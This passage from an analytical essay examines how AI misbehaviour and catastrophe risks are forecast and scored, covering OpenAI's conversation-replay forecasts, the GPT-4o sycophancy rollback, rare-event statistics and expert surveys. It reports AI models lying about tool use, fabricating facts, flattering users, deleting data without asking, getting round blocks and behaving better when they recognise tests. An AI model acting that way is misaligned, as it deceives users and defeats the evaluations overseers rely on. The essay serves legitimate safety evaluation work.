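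A perfect forecast has an error of 1. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 2 if the real rate is 20, and also if it is 5. Ratios make sense here because the real rates for GPT-5.4 ran from 2 to 322 per 100,000, so a miss of five cases per 100,000 would be large in one category and small in another. The team added half a case to each count to avoid dividing by zero. The measure treats underestimates and overestimates as equally bad, though someone deciding whether to release a model might not.

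### The good results

OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 but says the worst errors can be roughly ten times larger. Across 60 pairs of forecasts and actual rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91, where 1 would mean the points lay exactly on a straight line.

The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. Any forecast that separates the common kinds from the rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 when the previous model's real rates are used as the forecast.

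It is harder to predict whether a given behaviour will become more or less common. The team compared its simulation on this task with the method OpenAI already used in its system cards, "challenging prompts" taken from real conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Both methods covered nine categories over three releases, or 27 changes in all.

| Size of the real change | Simulation got the direction right | Challenging prompts got it right |
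|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5 times | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases that the simulation predicted correctly and the prompts did not. Three of the five concern extremism. No model produced unsafe output on the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change each time, and the team counted that as a miss. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the prompts 7 of 10. It was fair to count them, because a test that every model passes is useless for predicting changes. But the result is stronger evidence that one saturated test failed in three cases than that the simulation is better in general.

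For the smaller changes, both methods did about as well as a coin.

### The last model's rate is hard to beat

The simplest forecast is that every rate will be the same as it was for the company's previous model, which had much the same users. This is a base rate from the narrowest possible reference class. The team registered the hypothesis that its simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the data did not support it.

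The test used a form of log score. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (*p* = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would look at least this good by chance about two times in three.

These are six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Real rate (GPT-5.4) | Error of the forecast | Error of "no change" |
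|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a sixfold fall, but the rate tripled. Across all 20 categories, the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, but the no-change rule was never off by more than a factor of about five. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the simulation method in its current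 form.

Three categories largely determine the average score. Compared with the no-change rule, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and best on lying about tools. It would have beaten the rule if fabricated facts were excluded, and fallen much further behind if lying about tools were excluded. One release is therefore too little evidence to conclude that simulation is worse than assuming no change.

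Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. It was closer than the no-change rule in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. Part of this difference is expected because the no-change rule's error is the full size of the change. The rule is therefore easier to beat when a rate moves a lot. When a rate hardly moves, the rule is almost exactly right, and a little noise or bias is enough to make the simulation less accurate than the rule.

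Before release, a developer knows which rates the simulation forecasts will change, but not which ones actually will. Going by the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from the old rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. In four of those, the forecast was closer than the old rate to the rate measured after release, so a forecast of a large change was about as likely to be worse than the old rate as better.

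One remedy is to treat the simulation as evidence for adjusting the base rate, and not as a replacement for it. Some errors in the simulation are much the same for every model, so comparing two simulations cancels them. The adjusted forecast is then

$$\text{old real rate} \times \frac{\text{simulated rate, new model}}{\text{simulated rate, old model}}$$

For hate, this adjustment gives 17.8 × 25.1 / 14.3, or about 31, which is closer to the real rate of 39 than either the original forecast or the old rate was. For non-violent wrongdoing, it gives 8.0, which is further from the real rate of 11.4 than the old rate of 13.2 was. The adjusted forecast beats the no-change rule in six of the nine categories that have the necessary figures. I calculated this after the fact on a few cases, so the adjustment would need testing on a new release.

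### When the forecasts were made

The team first registered its forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, weeks after the release. It checked the forecasts against real conversations from 12 to 26 March. The team says none of its members looked at the results until 21 April.

So the main forecasts were blind, but they were not made before release in the ordinary sense. The 6 March forecasts were, but they did not clearly beat either the no-change rule (*p* = 0.64) or rates estimated from the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.13). The April forecasts beat the rates from the challenging prompts (*p* = 0.006), but not the no-change rule (*p* = 0.20).

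After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in its figures for the competing methods. It had entered the old rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change rule look worse than it was. It had also made an error in the estimates from the challenging prompts, which became more accurate once corrected. With both corrections, the advantage over the challenging prompts shrank (*p* = 0.047), and the team warns against treating it as a confirmed result. Outsiders can see how much the figures changed because the earlier versions were registered.

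### Where the errors came from

A replay can go wrong because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people ask the new model different things from what they asked the old one. The team separated these by running GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{simulated on old conversations}}{\text{simulated on new conversations}}}_{\text{change in use}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{simulated on new conversations}}{\text{real rate}}}_{\text{imperfect simulation}}$$

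The largest errors came mainly from imperfect simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what people will ask.

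Changes in use mattered less, but all these models were fairly similar, and a model with a new ability might attract quite different requests. Rates also drift while a single model is in use. For the typical category, they varied more during one model's time on ChatGPT than between that model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions during those periods. The rate after release therefore depends somewhat on which weeks one counts.

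The same language model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades both the forecast and the outcome, so its mistakes can make a forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose it wrongly flags 100 harmless replies in every 100,000, and the true rate of misbehaviour per 100,000 is 10 in the simulation and 40 after release. The measured rates would be 110 and 140, which differ by a factor of only 1.3, while the true rates differ by a factor of 4. For most of the dishonesty categories, the grader also relies on the tested model's written reasoning, so it would miss a lie if the model wrote nothing incriminating.

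For coding agents, the simulation also has to imitate the outside world. An agent may delete files or send messages, and letting an unreleased model do so on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The team had another language model make up the results of the agent's commands. At first, when a model was given a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5% once the simulator could consult a copy of the code, the original session, a store of past commands and results, and read-only network services. Guessing would give about 50%.

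### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the forecast will be too optimistic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it will misbehave in 0.2% of tests and 1.9% of real conversations. This also distorts comparisons between models. An older model with the same tendencies that recognized only half of the tests would misbehave in 1% of them, so the new model would appear five times safer even though it is no safer in real use.

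Those figures are invented, but models do recognise tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own sessions and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The tests often contained obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

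A model may be able to spot a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. In tests for scheming, which check whether a model will covertly work against the people in charge of it, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real conversations and 0.007% in replayed ones. Replaying real conversations thus removes most of the problem of models thinking about being tested, at least in chat and as far as their written reasoning reveals it.

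Conventional tests still matter for dangers that ordinary conversations don't bring out, but models' awareness of being tested is a serious problem for these tests. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. Apollo Research discounted its tests of Astra for this reason. It had done the same for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing, according to the system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Discounting such tests is sensible, and it means that a clean result should move an evaluator only slightly from the base rate she started with.

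### Can outsiders do the same?

Only developers have recent private conversations to replay. Outsiders could use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access. The OpenAI team replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4. The mean error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using the public data, the team also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

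That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old, about two-thirds of which contain no more than two messages from the user. But Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, give a less flattering picture with a slightly different set of models and categories. The correlation with real rates was 0.65, and to cover 95% of the real rates one would have to allow for an error of about 11 times in either direction. The public data did much worse on the six categories most connected with tools and long tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. (Ratios can become huge when one of the rates is close to zero, so a few categories may account for much of that.)

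Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the mean error for the dishonesty categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, although errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Outside evaluators could therefore use public conversations to notice that a chat model invents facts far more often than its rivals, but not to confirm a developer's claim that some behaviour has fallen by a third. They also couldn't check how accurate their own forecasts were, because the real rates are private. Sheahan and Carroll could score the WildChat forecasts only because they work at OpenAI. If developers published the rates they measure after release, outside evaluators could build a track record too.

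### What became of the next forecasts

OpenAI continued to publish such forecasts. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) estimated that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's replies would be flagged as potential harassment, before any other safeguards were applied. It called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some estimates.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that nobody could fairly check those forecasts because the simulation had changed too much. It put harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol at 8.6 per 100,000 and found no significant change from GPT-5.5. If so, most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 came from a change in how OpenAI measured harassment. Improving the method was reasonable, but OpenAI could have run the old version alongside the new one for one release so that the April forecasts could be checked.

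The July card gives a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those figures come from replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, so they measure how faithful the simulation is. They don't account for changes in what users ask or show whether the forecasts for GPT-5.6 came true.

One prediction in the card was partly checked. The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI suggested that Sol would seriously misbehave more often than GPT-5.5, for example by deleting cloud data without asking. When staff used Sol, monitoring found an increase of similar size. However, OpenAI published no scored forecast for this, and the simulation and the monitoring both concerned its own employees.

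The GPT-5.4 record could also be used to add ranges to the forecasts, which currently have none. Sixteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of about 2.25 of the real rate. If the next release resembled that one, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could have an 80% range of roughly 4 to 23, and its calibration could be tested. This works only if the method stays the same between releases. It also can't cover failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, which OpenAI considers too rare for the method.

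### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the rollout on 25 April, recognised a problem by 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

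OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before release. The new model generally did well on standard tests of behaviour. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and did not name sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests that fed into the release decision measured it.

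OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against data on users' reactions. It went with the data, and has since called this the wrong decision.

A flattering model was likely to do well on the A/B test. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the test used the same sort of ratings. A good result was therefore about as likely for a sycophantic update as for a sound one, and should have provided little reassurance.

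The testers' remark is harder to judge. If one update in ten has a serious flaw, and testers call the model "off" before 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones, their remark raises the probability of a flaw from 10% to 31%, which is surely enough to delay a release for a few days. If they make similar remarks before 60% of the sound updates, the probability rises to only 13%. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts before updates that turned out fine, and after a failure it is easy to remember the one warning that proved right. A company that recorded its testers' doubts before every release, and checked them later, would know how well those doubts predict flaws.

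OpenAI promised to let such doubts block future releases, even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. Replaying conversations might have revealed the problem, since the update changed how the model answered ordinary messages. But someone would still have had to grade the replies for sycophancy or notice it in the audit. The 20 categories in the 2026 study don't include sycophancy itself. One of the closest is emotional reliance, whose actual rate for GPT-5.4 was three times the forecast.

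## Can a probability be checked when the harm is rare or has never happened?

OpenAI's replay of old conversations can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Many of the harms people fear most from AI are rarer than that, and some have never happened. A tester who looks for one of these harms will usually find nothing, and how much that should reassure her depends partly on how many times she looked.

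### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails with the same probability *p* in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record, set this equal to 0.05:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

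When a series of trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%, and a model that failed at that rate would fail 3 million times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million trials without a failure.

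The bound is an upper limit, not a best guess. A tester who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would put the average rate at about 0.1% after 1,000 clean trials, and one with good evidence that such failures are rare would estimate a lower rate. A clean record can also show that a system has improved without showing that it is safe. Astra never tried to get round a block in OpenAI's test, while its predecessor tried in 5% of runs. If OpenAI had made 200 runs (an invented number), the rule would put Astra's rate below 1.5%. That is clearly better than 5%, but the upper limit is still far from zero.

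The count *n* should include only trials that could have revealed a failure, which may be far fewer than the tester ran. If her 1,000 prompts are 50 prompts reworded 20 times each, they may provide little more evidence than 50 trials would, and the bound rises to about 6%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 trials count and the bound is 3%. If the grader detects only 60% of failures, the bound is 0.5%.

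The rule also assumes that the test prompts come from the same mix as real use, and there is no simple correction when they don't. For example, someone who tries 10,000 wordings until one works sends a very different mix from the tester's.

### Why small probabilities are hard to score

It is hard to tell a good forecaster of rare events from a bad one. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 independent cases a 0.1% chance of a serious event, and another gives each a 1% chance. If the true rate is 0.1%, there is a 90% chance that no event occurs. If it is 1%, that chance is still 37%. It takes about 300 cases without an event to cast doubt on a 1% rate, and about 3,000 to cast doubt on a 0.1% rate. If companies made 30 major model releases a year, casting doubt on the 1% forecast would take ten years without an event.

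The table gives each forecaster's average scores for the two likeliest records. Lower is better.

| Record over 100 cases | Chance if true rate is 0.1% | Chance if true rate is 1% | Brier score, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% | Log score, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 90% | 37% | 0.000001 and 0.0001 | 0.001 and 0.010 |
| One event | 9% | 37% | 0.00998 and 0.00990 | 0.070 and 0.056 |

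If a few years pass without an event, the lower forecast scores better, even if it was wrong by a factor of ten, and a forecast of zero would score better still. After a single event, the higher forecast scores better, but the Brier scores differ by less than 1%, while the log scores differ by a quarter.

The expected Brier penalty for a wrong probability depends only on its distance from the true rate, so a tenfold error about a rare harm adds very little to the score. If the true rate is 0.1%, a forecast of 1% adds an expected 0.000081, the same as a forecast of 50.9% when the true rate is 50%. The log score adds 0.0067 for the first error, about 40 times what it adds for the second. It also penalises underestimates more than overestimates. A forecast of 0.1% when the true rate is 1% adds 0.014, about twice as much as the opposite mistake. The log score is therefore the better choice for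 rare harms, but it still needs hundreds or thousands of cases.

### Forecasting failures that tests don't show

Evaluators can work with fewer cases if each test gives more information than a pass or a fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures a query's "elicitation probability", which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model might refuse a question about making chlorine gas 9,999 times in 10,000 and answer it once. A single trial would almost certainly record a pass, even though the elicitation probability is 0.01% and may be higher for another wording of the question.

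With more queries, the most dangerous one is likely to be worse. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, try to predict how much worse. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

which rises as *p* rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the highest scores often follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution. In such a tail, the logarithm of the share of queries *S* that score above *ψ* falls along a straight line:

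$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad\text{so the top } \tfrac{1}{n} \text{ of queries score above}\qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The slope *a* is negative. (The paper prints the second formula with the sign of *b* reversed, which doesn't follow from the first.) The researchers estimate *a* and *b* from the ten highest scores in the test set, use them to calculate *Q* for a much larger *n*, and convert *Q* back into a probability.

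Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and on a Gumbel tail it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

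Jones and colleagues tested this on questions about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against held-out sets of 10,000 or more. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores without treating the highest ones separately. The next table gives average errors as factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

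| What they forecast | Gumbel tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query (chemical and biological) | 50 | 240 |
| Share of queries above a danger level, from 1,000 test queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test queries | 19 | 330 |
| Probability for the worst system prompt (power-seeking and similar choices) | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The errors in the last row are small partly because the model chose between only two answers, so its highest probabilities were large and left little room for error.

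An average error of 50 is large, although Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even those misses were small in absolute terms. The direction of the errors is more encouraging, because underestimates are more dangerous for a developer than overestimates, and the Gumbel method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

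In a harder test, the researchers sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that would make an answer useful. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Its forecasts came without ranges, so nobody can test their calibration.

All of these results come from 2024 models tested on held-out queries from the same source, not from real deployment. The largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. Real attackers also change their questions when they see what works.

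The method also assumes that the worst failures are extreme versions of milder ones that the tests detected. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a query contains a particular kind of password, which happens in 1 of every 50,000 queries. A set of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including such a query. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from ordinary queries, and a line through them would not reveal the problem.

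### Forecasts of harms without precedent

No one has measured the frequency of milder failures that could be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, so people ask experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

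One question was whether, by the end of 2050, an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031 and an even chance that it will come by 2035. They most often expected it to start with AI errors in critical infrastructure or with a cyberattack.

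The panel defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. It gave probabilities for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks. The middle row, for experts who were given no scenario, comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

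| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can't yet check these forecasts against outcomes, but we can check whether they are consistent with each other. If rapid progress had a 25% chance and slow progress 75%, the middle row should be 0.31%, 2% and 4%, which is close to the actual figures. This check is only approximate, because medians don't have to combine this way and progress could fall between rapid and slow. Even if the forecasts are consistent, they could all be ten times too high or too low.

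Another expert panel sounds far more worried. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. Much of the gap comes from the study's definition of a catastrophe, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

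The MIT figures are more comparable to LEAP's smaller harm event, for which the medians imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. Whether the two panels disagree depends on how the 18 risks overlap. If the risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but if one event would cause all 18, the chance could be as low as 10%. In a few years, the record should help show which reading was closer, at least for deaths and financial losses.

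### Should governments use these numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They first argued this in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology. They republished it in 2026 because these estimates had become prominent in public debate.

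Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways. The first is to use past cases, but extinction by AI has no useful reference class. The second is to deduce the risk from a reliable theory. Astronomers partly do this for asteroids, using physics and thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones should occur, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is to rely on personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while the median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

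In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a forecaster's good record is little reason to trust her estimates of tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event with one who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster has the better log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

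Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters are predicting different events, so luck swamps the small difference in skill. If they predict the same events, most of the luck cancels. Write *ε* for the 1% floor. The average advantage in log score is then about *ε*²/4 per forecast, with a variance of about *ε*²/4 as well, and the number of forecasts needed is

$$N \approx 1.645^2 \times \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}^2} = 2.7 \times \frac{4}{\varepsilon^2} \approx 108{,}000$$

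For the Brier score, the same calculation gives about 81,000 forecasts. Only about 1% of these concern events with probabilities below the floor, so roughly a thousand questions about unlikely events would be enough. Researchers could therefore detect a forecaster who exaggerates small risks if they could write a thousand independent questions of that sort and wait for the answers. They could do that for bank failures or rare software faults but not for human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about extinction still holds after the correction.

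They also suspect that forecasters exaggerate the risk. People who fear AI may be more likely to study it. The log score also penalizes a missed event heavily, so an unsure forecaster may pick the high end of her range. The second reason is weaker because, as they concede in a footnote to the essay, under a proper score she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, which is also the number needed to make a decision.

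Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doesn't address the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. A reader objects in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. One of the sceptical forecasters in a study by the institute wrote on the blog Astral Codex Ten that his group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was "frighteningly high".

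The institute has responded by collecting more forecasts and publishing the reasons behind them, and the two sides disagree less than the essay's title suggests. In the 2026 preface, AI as Normal Technology says that Narayanan advises LEAP and considers it extremely valuable. He and Kapoor object to treating estimates of existential risk as if they came from a validated method, but they are happy for governments to use forecasts of AI milestones, which people can score.

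One recommendation is to choose policies that would make sense across the whole range of estimates, which is good advice where such policies exist. Suppose, with invented costs, that a measure would halve the chance of a $10 trillion loss. If it costs $1 billion, it is worth taking whenever the chance is above 0.02%, so an official who believes LEAP's slow figure of 0.08% and one who believes the rapid figure of 1% should both want it. If it costs $25 billion, the threshold is 0.5%, and only the second official should want it. Whoever decides therefore has to judge the probability, even if she doesn't write down a number.

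### Smaller harms as a test

In September 2026, the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which language models forecast disasters. The columnist Tim Harford reports that Philip Tetlock, who ran the long study of political experts, is part of the project, and that the disasters range from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and might learn something from them about the larger ones.

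The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes the median of weekly forecasts from four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. On 10 September, the median probability of an AI catastrophe on LEAP's scale was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra). Harford, writing less than two weeks later, put the 2050 figure below 5%, so the median may already have moved.

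By the rule of three, it would take 30,000 years without the event to cast doubt on a forecast of 0.01% a year. Forecasts of smaller events are more practical to test. If AIRO gives 10% to each of 50 separate incidents and 15 of them happen, the models underestimated the risk of incidents of that size. Repeating a forecast every week doesn't speed this up, because 52 forecasts of one event still have only one outcome. An incident can also reach a threshold through financial damage alone (one level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages), so a good record might come mostly from forecasts of expensive cyberattacks.

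The step from small harms to large ones needs an assumption about how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow. For many natural hazards, the number of events that kill at least *x* people falls roughly as a power of *x*:

$$\text{events per year with at least } x \text{ deaths} \;\propto\; x^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose AI incidents that kill at least 1,000 people happen once a year on average. Incidents that kill at least 10,000 would then happen about every ten years if *α* = 1 and about every three years if *α* = 0.5. A decade of data might not be enough to tell which value is right. Yet incidents that kill at least 800 million would happen about every 800,000 years if *α* = 1 and about every 900 years if *α* = 0.5.

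Both could be wrong, because the worst disaster may not be a bigger version of the common ones. A large asteroid is the same sort of object as a small one, but an AI system that takes control of a country is doing something quite different from one that shuts down a power grid by mistake. There may be no series of small takeovers to learn from, and a good record of predicting outages might not show that AIRO's models can predict takeovers.

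The institute's case for trusting the models rests partly on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting ability, where one model matched superforecasters in July 2026. But ForecastBench tests questions that are answered early, and in the 2022 tournament people with good general forecasting records did badly on AI. Their errors may reflect one big surprise counted many times. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with the institute's staff, raises another possibility, that forecasters' usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for a technology changing this fast. If so, a forecaster's success in other fields is a poor reason to trust her on catastrophic AI risk.

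### Forecasts with a condition attached

Another approach is to forecast events that would change people's minds about the larger risk. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions about such events.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2028 some AI system will copy itself to outside computers and survive there for a month. If that happens, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 3%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 0.5% if it doesn't happen, since 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. In 2028 everyone will learn whether the event happened. If a sceptic had given the event a 5% chance and a more worried colleague 60%, its occurrence would favour the colleague's general view by 12 to 1, and its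 absence would favour the sceptic's by about 2.4 to 1.

So conditional questions can test views about the path to a disaster years before any disaster, but they don't test the last step. If the system copies itself, the rise from 1% to 3% is still as much a matter of judgement as before. The 0.5% forecast also becomes void, because it applied only if the system did not copy itself.

AIRO also uses conditional forecasts. The models forecast how capable the best AI system will be in six months, measured by an index of test results. When each model assumed a result at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. The index result will be public in March 2027, but the factor of 1.42 can't be scored then because it concerns a catastrophe.

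A conditional forecast can take years to check even when the outcome is known quickly. The median LEAP expert expected Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI should have the total within months of the year's end, but the scenarios describe progress through 2030, so nobody will know until then which forecast to compare with the total.

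Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as causal claims. Suppose forecasters think a catastrophe is more likely if governments restrict AI releases. They may believe that restrictions are harmful, or they may expect governments to impose them only after alarming incidents. Astral Codex Ten describes an attempt to separate causation from correlation using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times to see what the decision caused. About a year before that article, the institute had found that language models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Good results would show that models can tell causation from correlation in Freeciv, where the rules are known and every possible disaster is already in the program.

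### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

If an outcome is a century away, or would leave nobody to record it, organisers can use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Its inventors reason that, if people can't communicate, the best way to guess another careful person's answer is to work out the true answer. In a test on the effects of Covid policies, reciprocal scoring produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The 2022 tournament used it for its long-range questions.

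Scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's forecasts can show that they put in effort and understand each other's arguments. But if everyone on a panel believes a risk is 0.3% and the true risk is 3%, they can all still get perfect scores. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians now give later participants an easy answer to copy. A narrower spread of forecasts in the next tournament could reflect copying rather than new evidence.

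*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. This result is hard to interpret. These participants may have been better forecasters in general, or they may have been closer to the majority, which makes other people's views easier to guess.

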